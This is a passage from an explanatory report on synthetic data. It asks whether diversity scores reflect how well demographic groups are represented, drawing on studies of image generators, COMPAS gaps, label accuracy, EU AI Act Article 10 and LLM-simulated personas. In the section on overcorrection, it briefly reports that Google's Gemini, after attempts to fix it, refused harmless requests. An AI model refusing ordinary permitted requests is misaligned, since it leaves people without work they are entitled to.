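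Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also drew samples with a method that favours sets of records pointing in different directions. These samples scored highest on both diversity measures, one of which was how evenly the racial groups were represented. Yet the difference between predictions for white people and Native Americans was 0.214, much closer to the matching sample's figure.

### Measures that need group labels

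A developer can compute a diversity score from the similarities between records alone, but has to know which group each record belongs to in order to check any of the three ideals. *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Data*, GovTech Singapore's guide for public-sector developers, lists diversity and fairness separately. By "diversity and coverage" it means the full variability of the real data, including rare events, and it checks fairness by comparing groups.

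One measure of group shares is the Fairness Score, which Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, use to evaluate image generators:

*F* = 1 − Σ|*p* − 1/*D*| / (2(1 − 1/*D*))

Here *D* is the number of groups and *p* is each group's share. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the distances from one third are 0.367, 0.133 and 0.233, which add up to 0.733. Dividing by 2 × 2/3 = 1.333 gives 0.55, so the score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Equal shares score 1, and a dataset with only one group scores 0.

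The formula's target is equal shares. A dataset with exactly the same group proportions as the city scores 0.30, which is a poor result only if the developer wanted equal shares.

*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) collects 17 such measures, many from ecology. The effective number of groups applies the Vendi Score's calculation to the shares of labelled groups. Shannon evenness divides the entropy of those shares by its maximum for the number of groups present. The table shows these and some simpler measures for four datasets.

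| Measure | 33/33/33 | 70/20/10 | 80/15/5 | 50/50/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Score | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of groups | 3.00 | 2.23 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Shannon evenness | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Share of the largest group | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Number of groups present | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The last dataset scores better than the one that mirrors the city's proportions on every measure except the count of groups, even though it leaves out group C. But adding a single record from a missing group raises that count, a weakness that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues note. A minimum number of records per group avoids both problems, so a developer worried about exclusion should report the size of the smallest group alongside any summary score.

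In the earlier example of 500 men and 500 women, the Fairness Score for sex is a perfect 1 even though all 50 programmers are men. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend two measures for detecting this kind of bias. Cramér's V gives the overall strength of the association between group and category, from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.23, which is medium under the thresholds they quote. The small share of programmers, 5% of the collection, keeps it from being higher. Ducher's Z measures one combination at a time, from −1 to 1. For women programmers it is −1, the greatest possible under-representation.

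In a comparison of 20 facial expression datasets, those collected in laboratories had the most unequal shares of demographic groups but the weakest links between expression and both gender and age. Datasets of photographs from the internet had the most equal shares. A developer who checked only one of these biases could therefore pick the wrong dataset.

For targets other than equal shares, *DSAP* (2023) proposes comparing a dataset's demographic profile with any reference profile, which can come from another dataset or be written by hand. For the same purpose, Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, sum the squared differences between actual and target shares. The equal-share dataset has an error of 0 against an equal target and 0.33 against the city's shares.

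### The chance that a group appears at all

People often see a generator's output a few items at a time. If a generator produces a group with probability *q* and its outputs are independent, the chance that the group appears at least once in *M* outputs is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*M*. For a group with a probability of 5%, the chance is 56% in 16 images and reaches 95% at 59 images. If the generator repeats itself, its outputs are not independent, and it takes more images to reach the same chance.

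The more groups there are, the less likely a small batch is to include them all. Onoda and colleagues calculate that a perfectly even generator would show all five of their perceived-race categories in 86% of 16-image batches, but all ten combinations of perceived race and gender in only 7%. A missing combination in a small batch is therefore weak evidence that a generator is uneven.

Results pooled over many prompts can also look more diverse than the individual batches people see. In principle, a generator could get a perfect pooled score even if it showed every member of a given occupation as belonging to the same group. Onoda and colleagues trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by scoring each batch on its best example of every category, so that different images could count toward different groups. Across 200 occupations, the Fairness Score for perceived race rose from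 0.49 to 0.77 according to one classifier, but the share of 16-image batches containing all five categories rose only from 9% to 19%.

### Combinations of attributes

Everyone belongs to several groups at once, and the number of possible combinations is the number of values for each attribute multiplied together. Three ethnic groups, two sexes, five age bands and four districts make 120 combinations, or cells. If the developer spreads 1,000 records evenly, each cell gets about eight. Putting at least 30 in every cell requires 3,600 records. If the 1,000 records instead match the city's demographics and the attributes are unrelated, the 40 cells for group C average 1.25 records each.

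Balancing a dataset on one attribute at a time can still leave out people with particular combinations of attributes. For example, a dataset can be half women and half people over 40 without including any women over 40.

Asudeh and colleagues examined COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 people with criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica published. They used four attributes (sex, age band, race and marital status), which make 224 full combinations. Every value, such as "Hispanic" or "widowed", had at least ten records, but they found 65 gaps, meaning combinations of values with too few records. They counted only the most general gaps. For example, if the dataset has too few widowed Hispanic people, it must also have too few widowed Hispanic women, so the second gap isn't listed. Nineteen of the 65 involved just two attributes. The dataset contained only two widowed Hispanic people,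 both of whom had offended repeatedly, so a model could easily learn, wrongly, that widowed Hispanic people tend to reoffend.

They also tested whether a gap affects predictions by training a model to predict reoffending. They held back 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the data for testing. With no Hispanic women in the training data, the model was right for fewer than half of those 20, compared with 76% of people overall. Its accuracy for them rose as the number of Hispanic women in the training data increased to 20, 40, 60 and then 80, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. Each of the 20 test cases counts for 5 percentage points, so the exact point at which the gains shrank is uncertain.

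Filling every cell is usually too expensive, but one new record can help close several gaps. Asudeh and colleagues' algorithm looks for the fewest kinds of record that would cover every combination up to a chosen level of detail. After the researchers ruled out some implausible or uninformative combinations, the algorithm suggested adding five kinds of people to cover pairs of attributes in COMPAS. Someone who knows the field still has to decide which gaps matter. This is even more important for synthetic data, because a generator will produce any combination on request, including implausible ones such as pregnant men.

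### What a group label records

All these calculations assume that the labels are right. Surveys can ask people to describe themselves, but most photographs come without that information. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues labelled their datasets with FairFace, a classifier trained on 108,501 photographs that outside annotators had sorted by apparent race (seven categories), gender (two) and age (nine bands). The labels therefore reflect how a person looks to strangers, and the analysis doesn't represent anyone who doesn't fit the categories.

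Dominguez-Catena and colleagues defend perceived labels for their own purpose, arguing that a system given only an image of a face can discriminate only by how the face looks, so appearance is the relevant attribute. That argument works for emotion recognition from photographs, but it is much weaker for a medical dataset, where ancestry or sex may affect the illness itself, or for a text collection that ought to include people's own accounts of their lives.

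Synthetic data makes the problem worse because there is no real person behind a generated face who could state their identity. The face has only a perceived identity, and classifiers may be less accurate on generated faces. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues left artificial faces out of their study because automatic labelling can be unreliable for them. In a synthetic table, the group label is also generated, and the rest of the row may not match it.

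Classifier errors distort the counts of small groups most. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of group C and mislabels 3% of everyone else as members. In the dataset that matches the city, it finds 45 of the 50 members and wrongly adds about 28 others. The developer counts 73 members and concludes that the dataset passes a minimum of 60, but almost two in five of those records belong to other groups.

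Different classifiers can also give very different results for the same pictures. Onoda and colleagues scored the original Stable Diffusion model's images for perceived race with three automatic evaluators and got Fairness Scores of 0.29, 0.42 and 0.49. The 0.2 difference between the lowest and highest scores is about as large as the improvement from many attempts to make a generator fairer. Nizam and Davis measure skin tone instead of inferring race. A program can compute skin tone from the pixels, although lighting affects the result. Skin tone doesn't correspond neatly to race, so a dataset can meet a target for one and miss it for the other.

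### Who sets the target

To set a target distribution, someone has to choose a population, the attributes that matter and the shares to aim for. Chasalow and Levy use *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd, to show how much can depend on those choices. The Lynds wanted a town as representative as possible of American life. They chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents, then left its Black residents out of their results. Newspapers and churches treated the book as a portrait of the nation.

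A dataset that accurately matches a population can still be unfair. In the 1880s, according to the same paper, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two thirds of the standard benefit and justified this with mortality statistics. Campaigners replied that figures from the years around slavery could not predict the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. A model trained on a dataset that copies present conditions can likewise reproduce their injustices.

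Nizam and Davis let the user choose the proportion of each group. In their system, called target-based prompting, the user asks for pictures of, say, doctors, and chooses equal shares, published statistics or a custom mix. If the user chooses statistics, a language model looks up the figures and reports its sources and confidence. The system then divides the pictures among more specific prompts, such as "a doctor who is Asian", in the chosen proportions.

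One illustration in their paper gives a target for doctors of 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A medical school that wants its brochure to show the profession as it is might accept those figures. If it wants every applicant to feel welcome, it might prefer to match each group's share of the whole population or to show all groups equally. Statistics can't settle which of these is right.

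In a test with one image generator and ten high-status occupations, the method reduced the share of pictures showing the second-lightest of six skin types from 69% with ordinary prompts to 27% with an equal target. The two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30%. Two older methods, which add demographic terms or learned equivalents to prompts, overshot. One made between 77% and 93% of the people dark-skinned, depending on the status of the occupation, because the generator reacted much more strongly to requests for dark skin than for light skin.

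Nizam and Davis say that every target is a value judgement and that a user could choose an exclusionary one. Their system also relies on a language model to find the statistics, and the model can get them wrong. The system's main benefit is that the target is written down, so other people can see it and object.

### Too much diversity

In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini assistant's ability to generate images of people. Google had designed the system to show a range of people, and users had found that it did so even when the result was historically inaccurate. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) cite racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and female popes. They add that attempts to correct the system made it refuse harmless requests.

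A diversity score would not have detected the mistake. Making the soldiers more varied tends to raise it, and the Fairness Score rises too, because its target is equal shares for each group, whatever the prompt. Detecting the mistake requires a target that depends on what the user asked for.

Friedrich and colleagues built DivBench, a small benchmark of 60 prompts, on that principle. Twenty prompts leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 imply a race, such as "Maasai person". Precision is the share of attributes shown that are appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate attributes that are shown. For gender alone, a generator that shows only male farmers has perfect precision and a recall of one half. A generator that shows both male and female popes has perfect recall and a precision of one half.

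Most of the generators tested had high precision and much lower recall, so too little diversity was the more common fault. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall of the unmodified generators but inserted more inappropriate attributes. The best results overall came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 when a language model worked out which attributes a prompt left open and then rewrote the prompt. Context-sensitive targets can therefore reduce both faults at once, at least on 60 prompts with another AI model labelling the pictures.

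Some of the benchmark's own targets are debatable. For example, it treats "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office. That is correct for pictures of past presidents, but a child who asks for a picture of a president may be thinking of a future one.

### Representative data in EU law

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. It must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups the system is meant to be used on. Developers must consider the place and setting in which the system will be used. They must also look for and address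 biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The article gives no formula, minimum number or required diversity score. It ties the data to the intended purpose and the people affected, so matching a worldwide average or automatically giving every group an equal share would often be the wrong target. The wording "sufficiently representative" also allows extra records from small groups. A developer could reasonably argue that the city's 50 records from group C are proportionate but too few.

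The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Under those later dates, Article 10 does not yet bind developers in December 2026.

Article 10 also addresses the shortage of labels by letting developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only under strict safeguards and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Synthetic records can replace real ones in some of these checks, but a developer who needs to know a group's true share of the population, or a model's error rate for real members of that group, still has to get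 labels from real people.

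## Does a higher diversity score mean better coverage of groups?

A higher diversity score does not generally mean better coverage of groups. The second premise of the bias claim, that more variety improves the inclusion of groups, holds only when the developer includes group membership in the score and gives it enough weight.

### Counting topics instead of people

Suppose a developer has 100 generated news reports, each on one topic and about a member of either group A or group B. The similarity function is 1 for two reports that match in both topic and group, and 0 otherwise. The Vendi Score then equals the effective number of combinations of topic and group.

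| Dataset | Reports about B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five topics, each split evenly between A and B | 50 | 10 |
| Twenty topics, all about A | 0 | 20 |
| Nineteen topics about A and one about B, five reports each | 5 | 20 |

The second dataset scores twice as high as the first even though it leaves out group B. The third gets the same score as the second, although it has five reports about group B and the second has none. DCScore gives the same three results when its classifier separates the combinations sharply.

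This similarity function favors the claim because it treats a change of group as a complete difference. But it treats a change of topic the same way. If the topics stay fixed, the premise holds. Five topics about group A alone score 5, and splitting each topic evenly between the two groups doubles the score to 10. But a new prompt or model usually changes the topics, style and length along with the people, so a developer can't tell which change raised the score.

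### How alike the groups are under the similarity function

Embedding models rarely produce completely dissimilar embeddings for texts about different groups. Changing "he" to "she" in a film review leaves nearly all of the text, and probably most of the embedding, unchanged. The table shows how the Vendi Score of a two-group dataset depends on the similarity between the groups when nothing else varies.

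| Similarity between groups | All A | 90/10 split | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

At a similarity of 0.9, bringing group B from nothing to half of the dataset adds only 0.22 to the score.

Variation in topic can easily outweigh this effect. Suppose two reports on the same topic about different groups have a similarity of 0.9, and reports on different topics have a similarity of 0. If every topic has the same number of reports and the same split between groups, the score is the figure in the table times the number of topics. Ten topics with an even split score 12.2, 12 topics with a 90/10 split score 13.1, and 13 topics with reports only about group A score 13.0. The evenly split dataset scores lowest, even though it covers group B best.

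The way real images are compared can change which set gets the higher diversity score. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, computed Vendi Scores for nine sets of handwritten digits, some of them thinned, thickened or otherwise altered. When they compared raw pixels, the thinned digits had the highest score of the nine sets. When they used features from Inception, an image-recognition network, the same digits had the second-lowest. Adding 60,000 ordinary digits to the thinned ones lowered the pixel score from 38.2 to 30.5 but raised the Inception score from 5.45 to 5.62.

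A general score can also respond to one kind of difference and miss another that matters more for bias. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 pictures of ten everyday subjects, such as cars and houses, in 16 countries. An AI model answered questions about each picture and rated the upkeep of the main object from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent). The Vendi Score correlated at 0.56 with variety in the object's appearance but at only 0.06 with variety in its upkeep. A developer could therefore raise the score by adding cars of more colours and shapes, even if every car shown in a poor country was still damaged.

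### What happens when researchers remove a group

The obvious test is to compute a general diversity score for many datasets and check whether it rises and falls with the measured shares of groups. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 do anything like this. The Su benchmark used article topics, not demographic groups, as its categories. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) checks whether the Vendi Score matches people's judgments of which of two image sets varies more in a named attribute. This is a useful test of the score, but it doesn't show whether the score tracks group shares.

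Sourget and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They took 86,460 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, about half of them from women, and computed several measures for the whole dataset and for parts of it. The metadata measure in the last row is the average similarity between records in age, sex, scanner and X-ray angle, so a lower value means more diversity.

| Measure | Everyone | Women only | Men only | One scanner only (Philips) |
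|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score, raw pixels | 2.96 | 3.09 | 2.75 | 2.87 |
| Vendi Score, edge patterns | 28.5 | 27.5 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Vendi Score, Inception features | 5.24 | 5.19 | 5.07 | 6.07 |
| Metadata similarity (lower is more diverse) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Removing all the men raised the pixel-based Vendi Score by more than the margin of sampling error. With Inception features, it lowered the score by 0.05, or about 1%, which a developer would probably dismiss as noise. With edge patterns, removing the women lowered the score clearly, and removing the men lowered it slightly. Dropping half of the patients could therefore raise the score, lower it or barely change it, depending on the features and on which half was dropped.

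The metadata measure is a crude average, but it is the only one of the four that includes sex as an attribute, and it worsened in every case.

Better image features might not solve the problem. Sourget and colleagues interviewed a radiology resident who named the scanner as the main source of diversity in X-rays. The resident had learned that men and women differ in how common a disease is, not in how it looks in the image. If disease does look the same in both sexes, a good visual similarity function would probably not separate them, but a dataset without women would still lack what a model needs to learn how common the disease is among women. This evidence covers only one hospital and one pair of groups, though, and differences in skin tone or dialect are easier to detect from a photograph or a text.

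*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) also compares diversity scores with numbers of records, but country by country. The study used place names in captions to sort pictures from large web datasets by country, then computed a separate Vendi Score for each country's pictures of each of 20 subjects, such as houses and beaches. The rank correlation between a country's number of pictures and its score averaged 0.54 in one dataset and 0.67 in another, though this may be partly because larger samples tend to score higher. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but a lower score, because the Norwegian ones mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. This suggests that adding Mexican pictures would probably raise the whole dataset's score more than adding Norwegian ones, whichever country had too few records.

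### Choosing records by their diversity

Developers also use diversity scores to select records, for example when they generate far more than they can train on. If a higher score meant better coverage of groups, a selection that maximised the score would tend to include every group.

Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016), in *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, tested this with photographs of scientists from image searches, 200 from a search for men and 200 from one for women. They represented each photograph as a vector of local visual patterns and drew samples of 20 to 100. One method favoured sets whose vectors span a large volume, which happens when the vectors point in very different directions. Its samples were significantly less balanced by gender than samples drawn at random.

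Celis and colleagues don't explain this result, but the volume formula could explain it simply. Suppose the men's photographs vary along eight independent directions and the women's along two others. Any ten photographs with a volume above zero must then show eight men and two women, whatever their shares in the original collection, because a ninth man or a third woman would add no new direction. A method like this selects more photographs from groups that vary more in the chosen features, so it selects few from a group that those features describe poorly.

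Selecting for diversity can also improve a group's representation. In the experiment with Californian census records, a similar method produced the samples with the most even racial mix, probably because race was one of the columns. In the photographs, gender was only implicit in patterns of light and dark.

Researchers in this area correct the imbalance with quotas. When Celis and colleagues required half of each sample to be women, the volume was not detectably lower. The quota noticeably reduced the volume only when the collection itself was lopsided. In a larger set of scientists and painters where as few as 10% of the pictures showed men, there were too few distinct pictures of men to choose from. The method in a follow-up paper, *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018), lets the user set quotas that match the groups' shares of the collection,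 quotas that give every group the same number, or any others. The user has to choose among them on other grounds, because the diversity measure doesn't indicate which quotas are right.

Other measures of diversity need quotas too. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with two selections of four Nobel laureates, one that varies in age and another that is balanced by gender but does not vary in age. In *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search*, Ansari, Azizeddin and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing records to make the smallest distance between any two of them as large as possible may omit a group entirely.

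The most diverse selection of records can leave out a whole group. In a small example, group A has records at positions 0, 5 and 10 on a line, group B has records at 4 and 6, and the diversity score is the smallest distance between any two chosen records. The most diverse choice of three is 0, 5 and 10, which scores 5 but includes nobody from group B. Requiring one record from B lowers the best possible score to 4.

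Ansari and colleagues' algorithm starts from a selection that meets every quota and repeatedly swaps out records that are too close together, keeping the number from each group the same. For any fixed number of groups, it guarantees that the smallest distance between selected records is at least a quarter of the largest possible under the quotas. A version for two groups guarantees at least half. A developer can therefore fix the group shares with only a modest loss of diversity, but has to specify those shares.

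### Scoring the group labels alone

A developer could keep topics from affecting the score by computing it only on group labels. The score is then the effective number of groups, which has two weaknesses.

The score is symmetric, so it doesn't show which group has which share. A dataset that is 80% group A, 15% group B and 5% group C scores 1.85, and so does one that is 5% A, 15% B and 80% C. If one group is missing and the other two split 80/20, the score is 1.65 whichever group is missing. To find out which groups have too few records, the developer has to look at the shares themselves, and after that the score adds little.

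Like the Fairness Score, the score is also highest when all groups have equal shares, whatever the target distribution. It can therefore rise as a dataset moves away from the developer's target.

A diversity score calculated from labels may still depend on embeddings. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how image generators depict cultural artefacts, computes Vendi Scores from attributes such as country and continent. It labels each generated picture according to the artefact whose images the picture most resembles. If that match is wrong, the score is calculated using the wrong country.

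### When the premise holds

A higher diversity score means better coverage of groups when the similarity function explicitly includes the relevant attributes, the labels for those attributes are accurate, and the attributes have enough weight.

How much weight the score needs to give to group depends on what else varies in the data. Suppose the similarity of two reports is a weighted average of whether their topics match and whether their groups match, and a dataset has ten topics, each split evenly between groups A and B. If the group match has a weight of 10%, a dataset about group A alone needs 12 topics to get a higher score. If the weight is 50%, it needs 19. More weight on group makes a missing group harder to offset with other kinds of variety, but it can still be offset. A developer who needs a guarantee that every group is covered should set a separate minimum for each one.

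Three methods for making generated data more varied show what difference naming the attributes makes.

#### Naming locations in prompts

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, their paper on AttrPrompt. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for news articles in the style of the New York Times, specifying only the section of the newspaper. A classifier estimated that 68% of the articles were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa.

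To generate news articles, AttrPrompt added a subtopic, a length, a writing style and one of six continents to each prompt. It drew these at random from lists that ChatGPT suggested and the researchers edited. If each continent is equally likely, Africa appears in about one prompt in six. The articles had a larger vocabulary than those from the simple prompt, but a much smaller one than real articles.

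Coverage of locations improved because the researchers included location in the list of attributes to vary. For synthetic Amazon reviews, the same researchers varied the brand, product, customer satisfaction, style and length. Those attributes make reviews more diverse, but none of them concerns who wrote the review or where they live. The list also sets a target share for each group, usually implicitly. If six continents are equally likely, Oceania, with less than 1% of the world's people, gets as many articles as Asia.

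#### Guiding a generator with the Vendi Score

*Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) used the score to steer an image generator during generation. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, and the method makes two adjustments at every fifth step.

1. The first makes the unfinished picture less like those the generator has already made, by raising the Vendi Score of the new picture and the old ones together.
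2. The second keeps it close to reality, by lowering the Vendi Score of the new picture together with two real photographs of the same object.

They compared the generated pictures with GeoDE and DollarStreet, two collections of real photographs of everyday objects from around the world. The table shows F1, which here combines how realistic the generated pictures are with how much of the variety in the real photographs they cover.

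| Nudges used | GeoDE, average | GeoDE, worst region | DollarStreet, average | DollarStreet, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.448 | 0.442 |
| Away from earlier pictures | 0.399 | 0.356 | 0.457 | 0.444 |
| Towards real photographs | 0.446 | 0.427 | 0.492 | 0.480 |
| Both | 0.455 | 0.444 | 0.497 | 0.483 |

Most of the gain came from using the real photographs to nudge a diversity score down. Raising diversity alone did widen the range of pictures, and on GeoDE, coverage of the real variety rose from 0.337 to 0.470. But realism fell from 0.413 to 0.349, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. Some had impossible shapes or looked like old black-and-white film.

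Raising diversity alone also did not narrow the gap between regions on GeoDE, where the worst region stayed about 0.04 below the average. With both nudges, the gap shrank to 0.01. On DollarStreet, the gap was small from the start and grew slightly under every version.

Every prompt in this experiment named a region, as in "car in Africa", so the developer had fixed each region's share in advance, and the guidance could change only the variety within a region. The results support using the Vendi Score, together with real examples, to increase that variety, but they don't show that it adds missing regions to a dataset.

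#### Rewarding a list of categories

Onoda and colleagues named the groups directly when they trained Stable Diffusion with a method called MultiMaxPO. The method uses a scoring model to rate how well each picture in a set represents each category, then adds up the best rating for each category.

Suppose there are two categories and three pictures.

| | Rating for A | Rating for B |
|---|---|---|
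| Picture 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Picture 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Picture 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The set scores 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, a total of 1.6. In the simplest version of the method, a picture gets credit only where it has the highest rating, and the credit is the difference between that rating and the second highest. Picture 1 gets 0.1 for A, picture 3 gets 0.5 for B, and picture 2 gets nothing. Training therefore pushes the generator most strongly towards pictures like picture 3. If the method added up each picture's ratings first, all three would total 1 and none would have an advantage.

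Onoda and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, equal shares of each category maximise this kind of score. The expected number of categories in a set is the sum of each category's chance of appearing at least once. With five categories and five pictures, equal shares give 3.36 categories on average, while shares of 80%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 1.90.

They trained two generators and tested them on 200 occupations that were not in the training prompts. The table gives Fairness Scores before and after training, and a score of 1 means equal shares. Of the three evaluators, only CLIP was used in training, where it supplied the ratings.

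| Generator and categories | CLIP | Vision-language model | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, perceived race | 0.42 → 0.66 | 0.29 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, race and gender combined | 0.49 → 0.72 | 0.42 → 0.78 | 0.53 → 0.75 |
| FLUX.1-dev, perceived race | 0.33 → 0.47 | 0.12 → 0.29 | 0.39 → 0.58 |
| FLUX.1-dev, race and gender combined | 0.41 → 0.47 | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.52 |

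Shares became more equal on both generators under all three evaluators, and automatic measures of picture quality held steady. When the researchers rewarded each Stable Diffusion picture separately instead of as part of a set, the FairFace score for perceived race rose only from 0.49 to 0.52, so most of the gain seems to come from comparing pictures within a set. Gains were smaller on FLUX.1-dev, perhaps partly because its training used an eighth as many pictures per step.

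The same method can also diversify something unrelated to people. In another experiment, when Onoda and colleagues replaced the demographic categories with seven kinds of colour, such as red, warm and dark, the generator's coverage of colours rose by 57%.

Even naming the categories doesn't guarantee better coverage. MultiMaxPO can make a rare category more common, but it can't produce one that the generator never shows, and it doesn't reward groups outside the list. On FLUX.1-dev, it also didn't improve the balance between men and women in pictures of occupations. The training prompts had asked for people without giving an occupation, and on those prompts the generator favoured the opposite gender from the one it favoured in pictures of occupations. The balance improved only after the researchers added occupations to the training prompts.

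## Variety and accuracy within each group

The claim's third premise is that a dataset depicts the groups it includes with variety and accuracy. Within-group variety is how much the records of one group differ from each other. Within-group accuracy is how closely the facts and relations in a group's records, such as how common a disease is, match those among real members of the group. A dataset can include every group in the right proportion and still lack both variety and accuracy within each group.

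### Twenty invented patients

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are women. Heart disease affects 20% of the women and 60% of the men, or 40% of all patients. Patients of both sexes range in age from 25 to 90. A generator produces these 20 records, with a woman and a man in each row.

| Woman's age | Heart disease | Man's age | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Yes | 28 | No |
| 71 | No | 35 | No |
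| 71 | No | 41 | Yes |
| 72 | Yes | 47 | No |
| 70 | No | 53 | Yes |
| 72 | No | 58 | No |
| 71 | Yes | 64 | Yes |
| 70 | No | 69 | No |
| 72 | No | 77 | Yes |
| 71 | Yes | 86 | No |

The generated data has the right shares of women and men and the right overall disease rate, 8 patients in 20. But the rate is 40% in both sexes, while the true rates are 20% for women and 60% for men. The generated women are also all between 70 and 72 years old.

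A diversity score can rise when a generator loses a true link between sex and disease. The four combinations of sex and disease have an effective number of 3.60 among the real patients and 3.92 in the generated records. Whatever the shares in each column, if they are held fixed, the effective number of combinations is highest when the columns are unrelated.

### Simulated people

Most tests of within-group variety in text ask a language model to answer questions as a member of some group, then compare its answers with those of real members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, did this for 16 American identities, with 3,200 human participants and four models from 2023. They collected 100 free-text answers per group and question from each source. One question was what it is like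 to be a member of the group in American society today.

Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and on all four measures. Wang and colleagues call this flattening. When they sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-4's 100 answers to a question usually fell into only three. Models answering as non-binary people often described the same difficulty, that others ignore their pronouns. Real non-binary participants gave more complicated answers. One used both he/him and they/them, and another wrote about misconceptions over pronouns and over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

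The models also portrayed groups inaccurately. Wang and colleagues asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged to each group, then compared the models' answers with these imitations and with answers from actual group members. On the question about life in America, they made 24 comparisons per identity (four models, six measures). The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. GPT-4, asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

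A related fault is caricature, which *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines as simulated text that differs recognisably from the model's default answer and exaggerates traits associated with the persona. GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were among the most susceptible to caricature.

Newer models still have these faults. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to two large surveys, then measured how much of the variation in answers each attribute explained. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated these differences at least as much as the smallest one. Yet when the researchers asked the models for a probability for each answer, the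 overall distributions for the American survey were very close to the real ones, so comparing only those distributions would not have revealed the problem.

Chen and colleagues describe their finding as the opposite of flattening, because the models exaggerate differences between groups. But flattening in Wang's sense, the loss of differences within a group, has the same effect on their measure. If the variance between groups stays at 1 while the variance within them falls from 9 to 1, the share of the total explained by group membership rises from 10% to 50%, although the groups are no further apart.

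Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured both effects for American political parties. In this table, a value of 1 is the level among real respondents.

| Model | Surveys | Spread of answers within a party | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 0.83–0.91 | 2.5–3.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 3 | 0.56–0.63 | 3.2–4.3 |
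| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 | 0.41 | 7.6 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three, did worst. But it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other.

Giving the model more information about each person does not help much. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 studies of "digital twins", models of particular people built from their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins varied less than the people in 154 of those outcomes, and their accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for personas built from 14 demographic facts. Fine-tuning can partly help. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model trained on an earlier wave of a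 survey could predict which questions would divide people most, but still underestimated how divided they would be.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. One exception is *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a study of Bangladeshi personas defined by religion, gender or politics. Human answers got better ratings than model answers in every category.

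### Noise is not variety

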